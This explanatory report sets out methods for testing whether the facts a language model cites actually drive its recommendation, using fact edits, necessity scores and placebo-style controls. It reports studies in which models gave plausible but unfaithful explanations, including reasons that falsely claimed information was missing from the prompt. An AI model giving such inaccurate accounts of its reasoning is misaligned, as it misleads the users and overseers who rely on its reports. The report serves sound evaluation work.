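# Testing whether the facts a language model cites actually drive its recommendation

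## What it means for a fact to drive a recommendation

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask these models for advice on choices, such as which supplier to hire or which financial adviser suits a client, and the models usually justify their recommendations by citing facts from the material the user supplied. Those facts may sound like good reasons even if they had no effect on the recommendation. The direct way to check is to change one cited fact, keep everything else the same, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes.

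### How a model produces a choice and its reasons

A prompt is the text given to a model. The model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. According to the lecture slides in Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025), models are trained to guess the next word across a very large amount of text, and they generate text by sampling from the resulting probabilities. Each new token is added to the text and helps determine the next one, a loop that *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2024) describes for text completion.

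Sampling temperature controls how much chance affects which token a model picks. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery gives the formula as p = softmax(z / T), where z is the model's raw scores for the candidate tokens, T is the temperature, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If only the tokens "A" and "B" are in contention and A's raw score is higher by 1, the model picks A in 73% of runs at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines greedy decoding as always taking the most probable token. Greedy decoding removes chance and so makes runs easier to repeat, but it hides any change in probability that leaves the same token most probable. An edit that cut A's lead from 1 to 0.2 would lower its share to 55% at T = 1, but greedy decoding would still pick A every time.

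A model generates its recommendation and its explanation in the same loop, so their order matters. If it writes "Supplier A" first, it computes the reasons from text that already contains that name, so it is likely to give reasons that favour A, whatever determined the choice. If the reasons come first, a format known as chain of thought, they can affect the answer but may not. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained to explain a given answer with models trained to explain without being conditioned on one. Neither arrangement was consistently more faithful, and in most cases the models that explained without the answer did worse. The models were versions of T5-base, which is tiny by current standards, so the result is only a caution.

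### The supplier case and four possibilities

Suppose a buyer asks a model which of two firms should deliver refrigerated vaccines. Supplier B is 8% cheaper than supplier A, but it makes only 91% of its deliveries on time, compared with 98% for A, and it had a temperature failure last year. The model recommends A and cites two facts in its explanation, B's temperature failure and A's better punctuality. It calls the failure the decisive fact, but so far "decisive" is only the model's own label.

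Anything in the prompt then falls under one of four headings:

- Cited and influential: the model cites the temperature failure, and without the failure it would often choose B.
- Cited and idle: the model cites punctuality, but it would choose A just as often if both firms had the same record.
- Uncited and influential: the prompt happens to list A first, the explanation is silent about that, and with the order reversed the model often chooses B.
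- Uncited and idle: the explanation leaves out the price, and the model would choose A just as often if the two firms charged the same.

(Listing order is a feature of the prompt and not a fact about either firm, but it can move a choice in the same way.)

Atanasova and colleagues give a real example of an uncited influence. Their model classified the relation between the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and a description of a man in a black suit playing with a symphony as "neutral". Inserting "blue" before "suit" changed the answer to "contradiction", but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person, and it didn't mention the colour.

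Reading an explanation more closely won't show which of these headings a fact belongs under. Suppose two models recommend supplier A with identical explanations. When the temperature failure is removed from the prompt, one switches to B, while the other stays with A because A came first in the list. Training text presumably contains plenty of purchasing advice that counts a cold-chain failure against a carrier, so both models are likely to cite the failure whether or not it affects their choice.

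### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the source of the standard terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can rate only plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

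They make the same objection to measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. They also worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation may act on reasons that played no part in the prediction. The vaccine buyer faces a milder version of that risk. Having read that the failure was decisive, the buyer will expect the model to mark down the next carrier with a failure on its record, but the model may not.

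The model's paragraph might still be a good justification. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of relevant work in philosophy and psychology, uses "justification" only for an account of why a decision is good, which need not describe how the decision was made. A cold-chain failure is an excellent reason to avoid a vaccine carrier, whether or not it affected the model's recommendation.

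Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. This report uses behaviour under edits as its proxy, so an explanation is faithful to the extent that changing the facts it cites changes the recommendation. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend assessing degrees of faithfulness rather than labelling an explanation faithful or not, because every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input.

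### The same gap in people

Psychologists found the same problem in people decades earlier: they may not mention a factor that influenced their judgment, and may cite one that had no detectable effect. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when the interviewers asked about it. In another study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a messy crib. Of those who had read the passage, 86% said that it increased the scene's emotional impact, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings.

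An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported in the same article, suggests where such reasons come from. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied five facts, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how each fact had affected their judgements of her. Their answers correlated 0.94 with the measured effects for her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her. Other people, who guessed how such facts would affect them without seeing the file, were about as accurate on intelligence and about as inaccurate on liking. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what would plausibly influence a judgement, which give correct answers when the real cause is also the obvious one.

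In the supplier case, too, a model could cite the temperature failure and be right merely because failures of that kind usually matter.

The pessimistic reading of these studies has critics. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, which is the proper object of introspection. Better evidence now comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), in which Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then state how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the stated weights and the weights that best fitted the choices ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies,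 and the choosers described their own decisions more accurately than observers who had seen every choice. People's stated reasons are sometimes accurate and sometimes invented, and their quality seems to depend heavily on the task. Neither finding is much evidence about language models, which are a different kind of thing, but the method does transfer, because in both cases the experimenters varied the facts and compared the stated reasons with how the choices changed.

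### Why a stated reason makes a prediction

A reason can be checked this way because it answers a question that contains a comparison. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* treats this contrastive form as one of the most important findings in the literature. The alternative that did not happen is called the foil. The vaccine buyer's question is why A rather than B, so B is the foil.

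The philosopher Peter Lipton argues in *Making a Difference* that a good answer must cite a cause that made the difference between what happened and the foil. His example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford. An invitation from Monash explains this only if Oxford did not invite him too. Similarly, B's temperature failure explains the choice of A only if A had no such failure. The fact that vaccines need refrigeration doesn't explain why A was chosen over B, since it applies to both firms.

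If the failure made the difference, removing it should make the choice of A less likely. Lipton compares contrastive explanation with the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's version of the controlled experiment, in which an investigator looks for the one respect in which two otherwise similar cases differ. He says people would ideally compare a case with itself, as it is and as it might have been. Investigators can't do this with a patient or a famine, so they settle for a similar patient or a neighbouring country. They can easily do something very close to it with a language model by running the same model on the same prompt twice, with one fact altered the second time.

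Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, ran tests of this form on small open models. In one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to choose the answer to a question about film directors from six candidates, each with a short profile. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, giving as its reason that the profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a date of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same place did not change its choice. The stated reason therefore had some effect on the choice in that item, though results across the whole study were mixed.

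### Influence, necessity and sufficiency

To put a number on the prediction, write x for the prompt, y for the model's original recommendation, and x₋f for the prompt with one fact, f, changed. The influence of the fact is

Influence(f) = P(y | x) − P(y | x₋f)

or the drop in the probability of the recommendation when the fact changes and everything else stays put. If the model picks A in 90% of runs on the original prompt, and in 30% once B has a clean temperature record, the failure has an influence of 0.60. An idle fact has an influence near zero. A fact that counted against the recommendation has a negative one: if B's lower price matters at all, removing the discount should make A more likely. Part of any change may come from the mere act of editing, which is why the test also needs matched controls, edits of similar size that leave the tested fact alone.

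*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses two related scores. Let M(x) be the model's output on prompt x, x₊f the prompt that keeps fact f and removes the other changeable facts, and n the number of valid runs on the edited prompt.

Necessity score(f) = (runs in which M(x₋f) ≠ y) / n

Sufficiency score(f) = (runs in which M(x₊f) = y) / n

The necessity score is how often changing a fact changes the recommendation, and the sufficiency score is how often the recommendation stays the same when the other facts are removed. Pawar and colleagues computed both for a model that matched clients to financial advisers. To measure necessity, they replaced one of 18 client details with a very different value. To measure sufficiency, they kept that detail, replaced the other 17 with the word "unknown", and left the list of advisers intact. In the supplier example, the sufficiency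 test would keep B's temperature failure and blank out the prices and delivery records.

Necessity and influence are closely related. In the example above, the model switches away from A in 70% of runs after the edit, so the necessity score is 0.70. But it already chose B in 10% of runs without the edit, and subtracting that 0.10 gives the influence of 0.60. If the unedited prompt always yields A, as it should under greedy decoding, the two scores are equal.

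A fact's sufficiency score can differ from its necessity score. Suppose the temperature failure and the late deliveries are each enough to rule B out. Changing only one of them leaves A as the recommendation, so each has a necessity score of zero and a sufficiency score of one. This is called overdetermination. If instead the failure tips the choice only in combination with the late deliveries, its necessity score is one and its sufficiency score may be zero. A high sufficiency score can also mislead if the model picks A when both profiles are blank, because almost any fact would then appear to preserve the choice.

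All of these quantities concern the model's inputs and outputs. Pawar and colleagues do not claim to recover internal reasoning, and Rastogi notes that a switch after an edit could result from mechanisms other than sensitivity to the stated criterion. For instance, deleting the temperature failure might lead the model to weight price more heavily, a possibility that Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge for their own insertions. The recommendation would still depend on the failure in the sense that matters to a buyer deciding what to expect from the next prompt, but edits to the prompt do not show how the network gets from the failure to "Supplier A".

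## Stating the claim and changing the fact

A buyer cannot test the word "decisive" as it stands, so the buyer first needs to turn the explanation into a testable prediction about one edit to the prompt. The buyer then needs to make an edit that changes the fact and as little else as possible.

### Writing the prediction down

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 runs, the model misstated the function's range, saying that randomNum(10, 2) returns 2 to 9 when it actually returns 2 to 11. The names "max" and "min" may have misled it. If so, renaming them "a" and "b" should remove the error. With the new names, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs.

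Karvonen and colleagues write all their predictions in the same form. It consists of a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, the share of runs in which the behaviour occurs on the original prompt, a description of the edit, and a prediction that the edit will change that share by at least 30 percentage points. For the vaccine buyer it might read:

- Behaviour: does the answer recommend supplier A, and only A?
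- Baseline: yes in 27 of 30 runs, or 90%.
- Edit: the line reporting B's temperature failure now reports that B had no temperature failures last year. Nothing else changes.
- Prediction: the share falls by at least 30 points, and the lost runs go to B.

The tester should define the behaviour in writing before running the edited prompt, because afterwards almost any result can pass for confirmation. Suppose the edit clears B's record and the model then proposes splitting the contract between the two firms. A tester who had not defined the behaviour could count that as a move away from A or as a refusal to choose B, depending on which result they wanted. Karvonen and colleagues settle on the yes-or-no question while they have only the original responses, and a separate model then applies the same question to every later batch.

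Their predictions allow a change in either direction, which makes sense when searching for anything that affects the recommendation. A stated reason implies a direction, so if the model recommends A more often once the failure is removed, that contradicts the explanation, however large the increase. The prediction should also name the foil, which here is B. If there were a third supplier, C, runs that moved from A to C would be weak support for an explanation that cites a complaint about B.

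The threshold also needs thought. In building their dataset, Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true only if the share moved by 50 points or more and as false if it moved by 15 or less, and they left out the cases in between. A buyer has to deal with those cases too. A 30-point fall from 90% would leave A at 60%, still the usual recommendation, so it would show that the failure mattered without showing that it was decisive. If the model calls a fact decisive, it seems fairer to predict that A will lose its majority.

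An explanation also implies something about the facts it omits. If the model never mentions price, the buyer will assume that price made little difference. The tester can record this as a second prediction, that giving the two firms the same price should leave A's share roughly unchanged.

Some explanations are too vague to test this way. "B seems less reliable overall" could refer to the failure, the late deliveries or both. Karvonen and colleagues had a model grade each proposed cause from 1, a loose association, to 4, a concrete mechanism, and kept those graded 3 or higher. Rastogi found a related problem in 15.7% of the items in the study, where the model's reason for rejecting a candidate only ranked it below the winner, without identifying anything missing from its profile. Dropping such cases without saying so makes the model's explanations look more precise than they are, so it's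 worth reporting how many there were.

### Asking for the reasons

The prediction is only as good as the explanation behind it, and the explanation depends on how the tester asks.

The model can give its answer before or after its reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls these orders predict-then-explain and explain-then-predict. A fact edit can test either order, but it tests slightly different things. If the answer comes first, the edit cannot affect it through the explanation, because the model has not written the explanation yet. If the reasons come first, the edit can change the answer by changing the reasons. For example, once the failure is removed, the model no longer writes a sentence condemning B, and without that sentence it may no longer choose A. A result for one order may not hold for the other, so the tester should use the same order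 as the buyer.

Asking a model to give reasons after its answer can still change the answer. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, a 2022 paper on GPT-3 and other models, tested prompts containing worked examples with explanations. These examples affected the predictions even when the model wrote its answer first. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, points to later studies in which asking for an explanation made predictions worse, and it argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from the explanation. Separating the two completely would leave the buyer with a recommendation from one prompt and reasons from another. A simpler precaution is to keep the request for reasons, word for word, in both the original and the edited prompt, so that the request can't by itself account for a difference between the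 answers.

Rastogi measured how often models say what a rejected candidate lacked, with and without being asked. Three small open models answered the same 40 questions, each with several candidates and a short profile of each one. The models gave this kind of reason in 20.8% of items without being asked, and in 72.5% when Rastogi asked directly which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile was missing. In more than half of the items, then, they gave such a reason only because they were asked. Accuracy hardly changed (68.4% against 68.2%), so asking didn't make the answers worse on average, but the models may not have chosen the same candidate in every item.

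About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because they named something as missing that the profile contained. The rate was nearly identical whether the model volunteered the complaint (31.6%) or gave it on request (31.8%). In the supplier case, the model might reject B because its profile "gives no delivery record" when the profile lists 91% on-time delivery. The model may have misread the profile and acted on the misreading, but the figure is already there, so adding it again would only test whether repetition helps. The tester should therefore compare each stated reason with the prompt before designing an edit, and should report false reasons separately.

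The other big choice is how to word the prompt. Pawar and colleagues compared 13 prompt formats for getting three ranked reasons out of a model. The formats varied in numbering, tone, layout and whether they disclosed the evaluation. Twelve let the model word its reasons freely, and the thirteenth made it choose from a fixed list. For the adviser-matching task, the list held the 18 client details. For a second task, rating how dangerous a user's prompt was, it held eight categories of risk. To measure instability, they submitted the same input again and calculated the fraction of the three positions whose text changed.

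| Task | Free wording | Fixed names |
|---|---|---|
| Matching clients to advisers | 0.929 | 0.235 |
| Rating risky prompts | 0.858 | 0.240 |

Part of this improvement comes simply from consistent naming. With free wording, "investible assets" on one run and "the client's wealth" on the next count as a change although the reason is the same, and fixed names prevent this. The rankings were still unstable with the list. On average, about 0.7 of the three positions changed on each repeat, so the reason ranked first on one run could be second, or absent, on the next. Pawar and colleagues chose the format because it let them identify the same fact each time, and they do not treat stability as evidence that the reasons are correct. They also tried four prompts that made the model construct or check its ranking more deliberately, for example by imagining changes to the input or criticising a first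 draft. None of the four consistently brought the rankings closer to the measured necessity scores.

A fixed list has drawbacks. The model cannot cite anything that is not on it, such as the order of the suppliers or a combination of two facts, and the list reminds it of facts it might otherwise have ignored. The surrounding instructions can also steer it. The adviser prompt told the model to consider whether the outcome would change if a detail were different, and to base its recommendation on the adviser's practice focus, target generation, typical assets and approach. This very likely pushed both the choice and the reasons toward the client's age and wealth. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an even tighter format, limiting its reference explanations to one word, and acknowledges only limited testing of freer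 formats. Long explanations raise a different problem, because one that lists every fact in the prompt can hardly miss the influential one. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) tested how length affects measures of faithfulness by varying the requested length from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

For a buyer who wants to test the explanations people actually read, a reasonable compromise is to let the model explain itself freely and then have a person or a second model match each reason to a passage in the prompt. The matching needs care because an explanation can mention a fact without relying on it. For example, "B is cheaper, but price is secondary here" mentions price but denies that it mattered. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) used a second model for the matching and told it to separate the facts an explanation merely mentions from those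 it presents as having influenced the answer.

The edited prompt should then go into a new conversation. If the earlier answer is still in the context, the model reads the edit alongside a paragraph in favor of A, which can offset the edit's effect, and it might take a request to decide again as a hint that A was wrong. Rastogi put every repeated question in a fresh single-turn prompt, so the model couldn't see its earlier rejection. Because the rerun is a second decision, it can show what the model does with the changed fact but is only indirect evidence about the first decision.

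### Five ways to change a fact

An edit can delete the fact, mask it, replace it with a contrasting value or a near one, or supply a missing fact. The table shows each edit applied to the supplier case.

| Edit | Supplier example | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | Cut the line about B's temperature failure | Whether the choice depends on having the fact in the prompt | The model may infer the fact from what remains |
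| Mask | "Temperature failures last year: [UNKNOWN]" | How the model chooses when it knows that a value is missing | A blank may count against B in its own right |
| Contrasting value | "Temperature failures last year: none" | Whether the opposite fact leads to a different choice | The new value may be a reason in itself |
| Near value | A 35-minute failure in place of a 40-minute one | Whether a small difference matters | An important fact can survive a small change |
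| Supply a missing fact | The model objects that B's profile mentions no backup generators, so add that B has them | Whether the stated gap affected the choice | The added fact may be a merit and not just the end of a gap |

Deletion works best when the fact has its own passage. In the risk-rating task, Pawar and colleagues built each prompt from an ordinary request and three or four separate risky passages, so they could remove one passage and leave sensible text behind. Deletion is harder in ordinary documents, where other sentences may refer to the deleted fact. Matton and colleagues describe a medical question from which a model deleted an ultrasound finding of a 6-cm mass, but the question still ended by asking what kind of cell "this adnexal mass" came from.

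Masking keeps the sentence or form intact but shows the model that something is missing. Pawar and colleagues avoided it as their main edit for client details because an unfamiliar blank might itself affect the recommendation. Older evidence from small models supports this concern. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) completely obscured reviews that models had classified as positive or negative, and the label still stayed the same in half of the cases. One model, Gemma-2B, called every obscured review negative, and Llama 3 noted that the review was missing in only 19% of cases. Masking can therefore bring out a default answer. If the model's default is A, masking the failure will leave the recommendation at A, and the failure will seem to have had no influence even if it had plenty.

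The words around a mask can also reveal what it hides. In "B did [UNKNOWN] meet the temperature standard", the hidden word is easy to guess because English puts "not" after an auxiliary verb. *RORA* (2024), a method for evaluating written rationales, rejected masking partly because models could exploit such clues in pilot experiments.

Replacing the value avoids both problems. Pawar and colleagues moved an income or age band to the matching position at the opposite end of its list, flipped yes-or-no details, turned a rating of x out of 10 into 11 − x, and replaced free text with the alternative that shared the fewest words with it. These rules are easy to automate, but they don't always produce a contrast. A rating of 10 becomes 1, but a rating of 5 becomes 6, so facts with middling values may get low necessity scores only because the edit barely changed them. Text that shares few words with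 the original can also mean nearly the same thing, as with "no failures" and "zero incidents".

An edit that does change the fact can also change too much. If the tester replaces B's failure with "B won an industry award for cold-chain safety", the model might switch to B because of the award. "B had no temperature failures last year" is a better edit because it changes the cited fact and adds little praise.

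Pawar and colleagues compared these methods on two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaged the necessity scores by the rank the model gave each reason. In adviser matching, contrasting values gave 0.615 for first-ranked reasons, 0.438 for second-ranked and 0.322 for third-ranked. Masking gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Both methods put the three ranks in the same order, which is reassuring if the question is whether higher-ranked reasons matter more. But the score for second-ranked reasons was almost a quarter lower with masking, and only the type of edit had changed. It therefore makes little sense to compare a score from a masking study with one from a substitution study, or to set a threshold without specifying the type of edit.

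The researchers tested near values on a separate set of cases, moving bands to a neighbouring one and ratings by one point. For first-ranked reasons in adviser matching, the necessity score was 0.573 with contrasting values and 0.412 with near ones. In the risk task, where the near edit replaced a risky passage with another of the same category, the score fell from 0.706 to 0.311. The near-value scores for second-ranked and third-ranked reasons were similar (0.331 and 0.307). Stronger changes to a fact therefore had stronger effects, as they should if the model responds to content. But the near-value scores were still high. Swapping one risky passage for another of the same kind changed the rating in roughly three cases in ten. This is probably partly because the study counted even a one-point move on the five-point scale as a change, but a tester who had seen only the 0.311 might have attributed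 it to the cited fact.

A yes-or-no fact also has no near values to test. Near values are most useful once a larger edit has shown an effect and the tester wants to find the point at which the recommendation changes, for example whether the model starts to prefer B at 94% or at 97% punctuality.

If a model rejects a candidate because a fact is missing, a tester can supply the fact. In the film question described earlier, Rastogi copied the missing death date from another candidate's profile and changed the subject of the sentence. The date was not true of the film that received it, but it still answered the complaint, which was only that the profile gave no date. However, if the question asks whose director died later, a late enough date may make the repaired candidate the right answer. A switch to that candidate might then show that the model used new evidence well, not that it was sensitive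 to the original complaint. Rastogi excluded items in which the rejected candidate was already the correct answer but could check the inserted dates against the question in only a small minority of cases. In the supplier example, "B's depots have backup generators" has the same problem, because it fills the omission but also gives the model a reason to choose B. "B's backup generators are due for inspection" would fill the omission too, while favoring B less.

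The choice between these methods should depend on the prediction. A buyer needs an edit that states a clean record to learn how the model would treat a carrier with one, and a mask to learn what happens when applicants leave a section blank. Sometimes no replacement has a clear meaning. Matton and colleagues used only removal on their medical questions because they found it hard to say what a small change in a clinical measurement should imply, such as a heart-function reading that rises from 30 to 35.

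### Why the rest does not stay fixed

The definition of influence requires everything but the fact to stay the same. A tester can change six words of a prompt and leave the others alone, but *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that even an exact change in wording causes an inexact change in meaning, because vocabulary, sentence structure and word statistics change along with the fact. For example, "B had no temperature failures", "B's temperature record is clean" and "B has never spoiled a shipment" all remove the failure, and a model might respond differently to each. The question "What is the effect of this fact?" therefore does not specify a single hypothetical prompt, and statisticians call such an intervention ill-defined.

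This matters more in some cases than in others. Karvonen and colleagues described their edits by intent, such as removing a character from a story, and had a second agent carry out each description from scratch. About 90% of the results reproduced, which is encouraging, but they had already filtered for behaviours with a concrete cause and for effects that were either large or small. Close cases would probably reproduce less often. Trying two or three wordings of the same edit is an easy safeguard.

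An edit can also fail because the rest of the document still reflects the original fact. The supplier file might mention the failure again, for example in a reference letter saying that B "has replaced its cooling units since the incident". If the tester edits only the main table, the model can still see the failure, so a small effect proves little. Matton and colleagues found such errors in edits that a model wrote. One removed the word "man" to hide a patient's gender but left "he" and "his" in the text. Another swapped the sexual orientations of two friends in the first sentence but not in the second.

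Facts derived from the edited one are harder to handle because there is no single right way to treat them. Suppose the file gives each supplier a quality score, and B's 71 out of 100 reflects a 15-point penalty for the failure. If the tester deletes the failure and keeps the 71, the score still reflects the failure. If the tester also raises the score to 86, two things have changed. The first version tests whether the failure matters beyond its effect on the score, and the second tests whether it matters at all, including through the score. A buyer who wants to know what would happen if a supplier had no failure needs the second, since that supplier would have the higher score. Either way, the written prediction should include the score. Matton and colleagues met an extreme case in their medical questions, where "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" were listed as separate facts but were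 the same words in the text. They sampled 15 questions from each of their two datasets and found overlapping facts in two questions from each.

Correlated facts usually go together, though they can't be calculated from one another. If one is deleted, the model may infer it from the others. Matton and colleagues give the example of a patient "noted to be anorexic" who also insists that she is fat and refuses hospital meals, so deleting the diagnosis may remove very little information. They expect this to be less of a problem when a fact is replaced, because the model can use the value stated in the text. But replacement can make the facts implausible together. A file in which B has a perfect temperature record and three customers' complaints about warm deliveries looks like a mistake, and the model may respond to the contradiction.

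*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) deals with correlated facts by using a causal graph, a diagram of which facts affect which, to decide what must stay constant. The prompt for the model that writes the edit then lists those facts. For instance, if a restaurant review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, an edit to the service should leave the praise for the food unchanged. This makes the model's task explicit, but it relies on the tester's beliefs about what causes what, and an unlikely combination of facts remains unlikely.

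Changing one fact in a prompt can also change what the model assumes about facts the prompt leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a grocery shopper and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal level. Only the price in the prompt changed, but when the model was asked to fill in missing details, a higher price led it to give a higher price at the last purchase, a higher price for the rival product and more days until expiry. Simulated demand also rose implausibly before falling as prices increased, whereas demand among 991 human respondents simply fell.

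Stating more facts in the prompt holds them fixed, and adding the shoppers' demographic details improved the curve somewhat. But Gui and Toubia found that stated facts become artificially prominent. If the prompt mentions the rival's price, the model gives it weight, even where a real shopper might never think of it. They recommend explaining the experimental design in the prompt, including that only the price varies. That works for simulating people but is less useful for testing a recommendation, because the prompt then differs from the one the buyer uses.

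Whether these silent inferences spoil a test depends on the claim. If B's discount grows from 8% to 40%, the model may infer that B skimps on refrigeration and favour A more strongly. That would confound a test of whether price itself drove the choice, but not a test of how the model treats very cheap suppliers, since the same inference will arise with the next cheap supplier. The prediction should specify whether it is about price itself or about very cheap suppliers.

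Names bring in knowledge from outside the prompt. If B is a real carrier whose failure made the news, the model may have learned about it in training, and deleting a line from the file will not remove that knowledge. Rastogi tried to check whether inserted facts contradicted true ones the models might already have learned, but none of the 474 items examined allowed the comparison, so the study leaves the question open. The usual remedy is to replace real names with neutral ones. The tester should first run the prompt with only the names changed. If A's share changes, the names themselves were influencing the recommendation, and a result obtained with "Supplier B" may not apply to the real firm.

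Finally, the rest of the prompt has to stay the same. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) drew new worked examples for each test item but used the same ones before and after each edit, so the edit was the only difference. Gui and Toubia used a single dated version of their model for the same reason.

### Checking each edit

Rastogi's program ran eight automatic checks on every set of edits before any model received it, and rejected the set if any check failed. Among other things, the missing fact had to be absent from the profile before the edit and present after it, and the inserted sentence could not contain another candidate's full title. The checks also required that no one have a birth date on or after their date of death, and that the question, the titles and the order of options remain identical.

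Several of these checks were weaker than they looked. No pair of inserted sentences could fail the rule that they must be of similar length, because the program had already selected them by length. The rule against naming another candidate matched only full titles, so it missed shorter mentions in 28.0% of the relevant sentences. The search for dates of death accepted "studied" followed by a year, since "studied" contains "died". The search for family relations matched "son" inside "person" and "Johnson" and misclassified 112 of 127 items. Rastogi found these problems by rebuilding the sentences and reading what the rules had matched, which is a good reason to do the same before trusting any such program.

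Rules of this kind also can't judge whether an edited question makes sense. Matton and colleagues reviewed 100 model-written edits by hand, checking whether the new question was coherent, whether the edit had changed every mention of the fact, and whether it had left the other facts alone. They found errors in 6% of the edits in a social-bias dataset and 10% in a medical one. One edit was meant to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman but also swapped their genders. Another was meant to delete a patient's vital signs but also deleted his body-mass index. Error rates of that size may hardly affect an average over hundreds of edits, but a single bad edit can invalidate the conclusion about one recommendation. Matton and colleagues separately checked the edits for every individual question they discussed.

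Karvonen and colleagues used a model for a similar job. It compared the original and edited prompts, described the difference and flagged edits that had changed several things at once. This flagging removed about a tenth of the claims. They did not give the model the outcome, so the outcome could not affect its description.

The following checks can run automatically:

- Compare the two prompts word by word and confirm that every difference lies in a passage that the prediction names.
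- Search the whole edited prompt for the old value, its synonyms and any pronouns that give it away, matching whole words only.
- Recalculate the totals, scores, rankings and dates that depend on the fact.
- Confirm that the question, the option order, the request for reasons, the worked examples, the model version and the sampling settings are the same.
- Feed each check some deliberately faulty edits to make sure that it can fail.

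A person, or a model that has not seen the new recommendation, should then read each edited prompt:

- Describe the change in one sentence and compare that sentence with the written prediction.
- Look for references that no longer refer to anything.
- Try to guess the old fact from what remains.
- Ask whether a supplier with this combination of facts could exist.
- Note any new reason for or against either supplier that the edit has introduced.
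- Accept or reject the edit before running it, and keep a count of the rejections.

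## Ruling out changes that any edit would cause

Suppose the vaccine buyer's edit passes every check. The original prompt yields supplier A in 90% of runs, and the prompt that removes the failure from B's temperature record yields A in 60%. The temperature failure may not explain the whole 30-point drop, because the edit also changed the wording of a line, perhaps changed its length, and put something new in one part of the file. A model's output can shift with any of those changes, whatever the new words mean, so a harmless edit in the same place might also have lowered A's share by 25 points. The only way to find out is to make some harmless edits and measure A's share after each one.

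### A gender swap and a paraphrase

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy, Goldberg and Wallace show how much difference this can make. They collected 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, leaving out any in which the patient's gender was clinically relevant. They swapped the gendered words in each question, such as "he" for "she", and gave both versions to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions. Other edits might have changed some of those answers too, so this figure alone doesn't show how often the patient's gender affects the diagnosis.

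The researchers then went back to the original questions, left the gender alone and had another model reword one randomly chosen sentence in each, changing about as much text as the gender swap had. The answer changed in 14.1% of cases, and chance could easily produce the 0.8-point difference from the gender swap (p = 0.27). A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.04). Gender probably had some effect on the larger model, but reporting the full 7.4% as that effect would overstate it about fivefold.

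Yang and colleagues describe the gender swap as a compound treatment, the statistical term for an intervention that makes several changes at once. A tester cannot change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing words, and the model may respond to the words. Researchers running drug trials face the same problem, because a patient who takes a drug also takes a pill, so they give other patients a pill without the drug. Yang and colleagues compare their paraphrase to that placebo. Statisticians have other remedies, such as defining the intervention more narrowly or showing that its effect is stable across several wordings, but a placebo directly measures the effect of the unwanted change.

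For a single prompt the correction is simple. Let x_c be the prompt after a harmless edit. The fact's influence, as defined earlier, is P(y | x) − P(y | x₋f), and the harmless edit lowers the same probability by P(y | x) − P(y | x_c). Subtracting one from the other cancels the original probability and leaves

Influence beyond the control = P(y | x_c) − P(y | x₋f)

The temperature failure accounts for 28 points if the buyer's harmless edit leaves A at 88%, but only 5 if it leaves A at 65%.

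### Published effects that shrank

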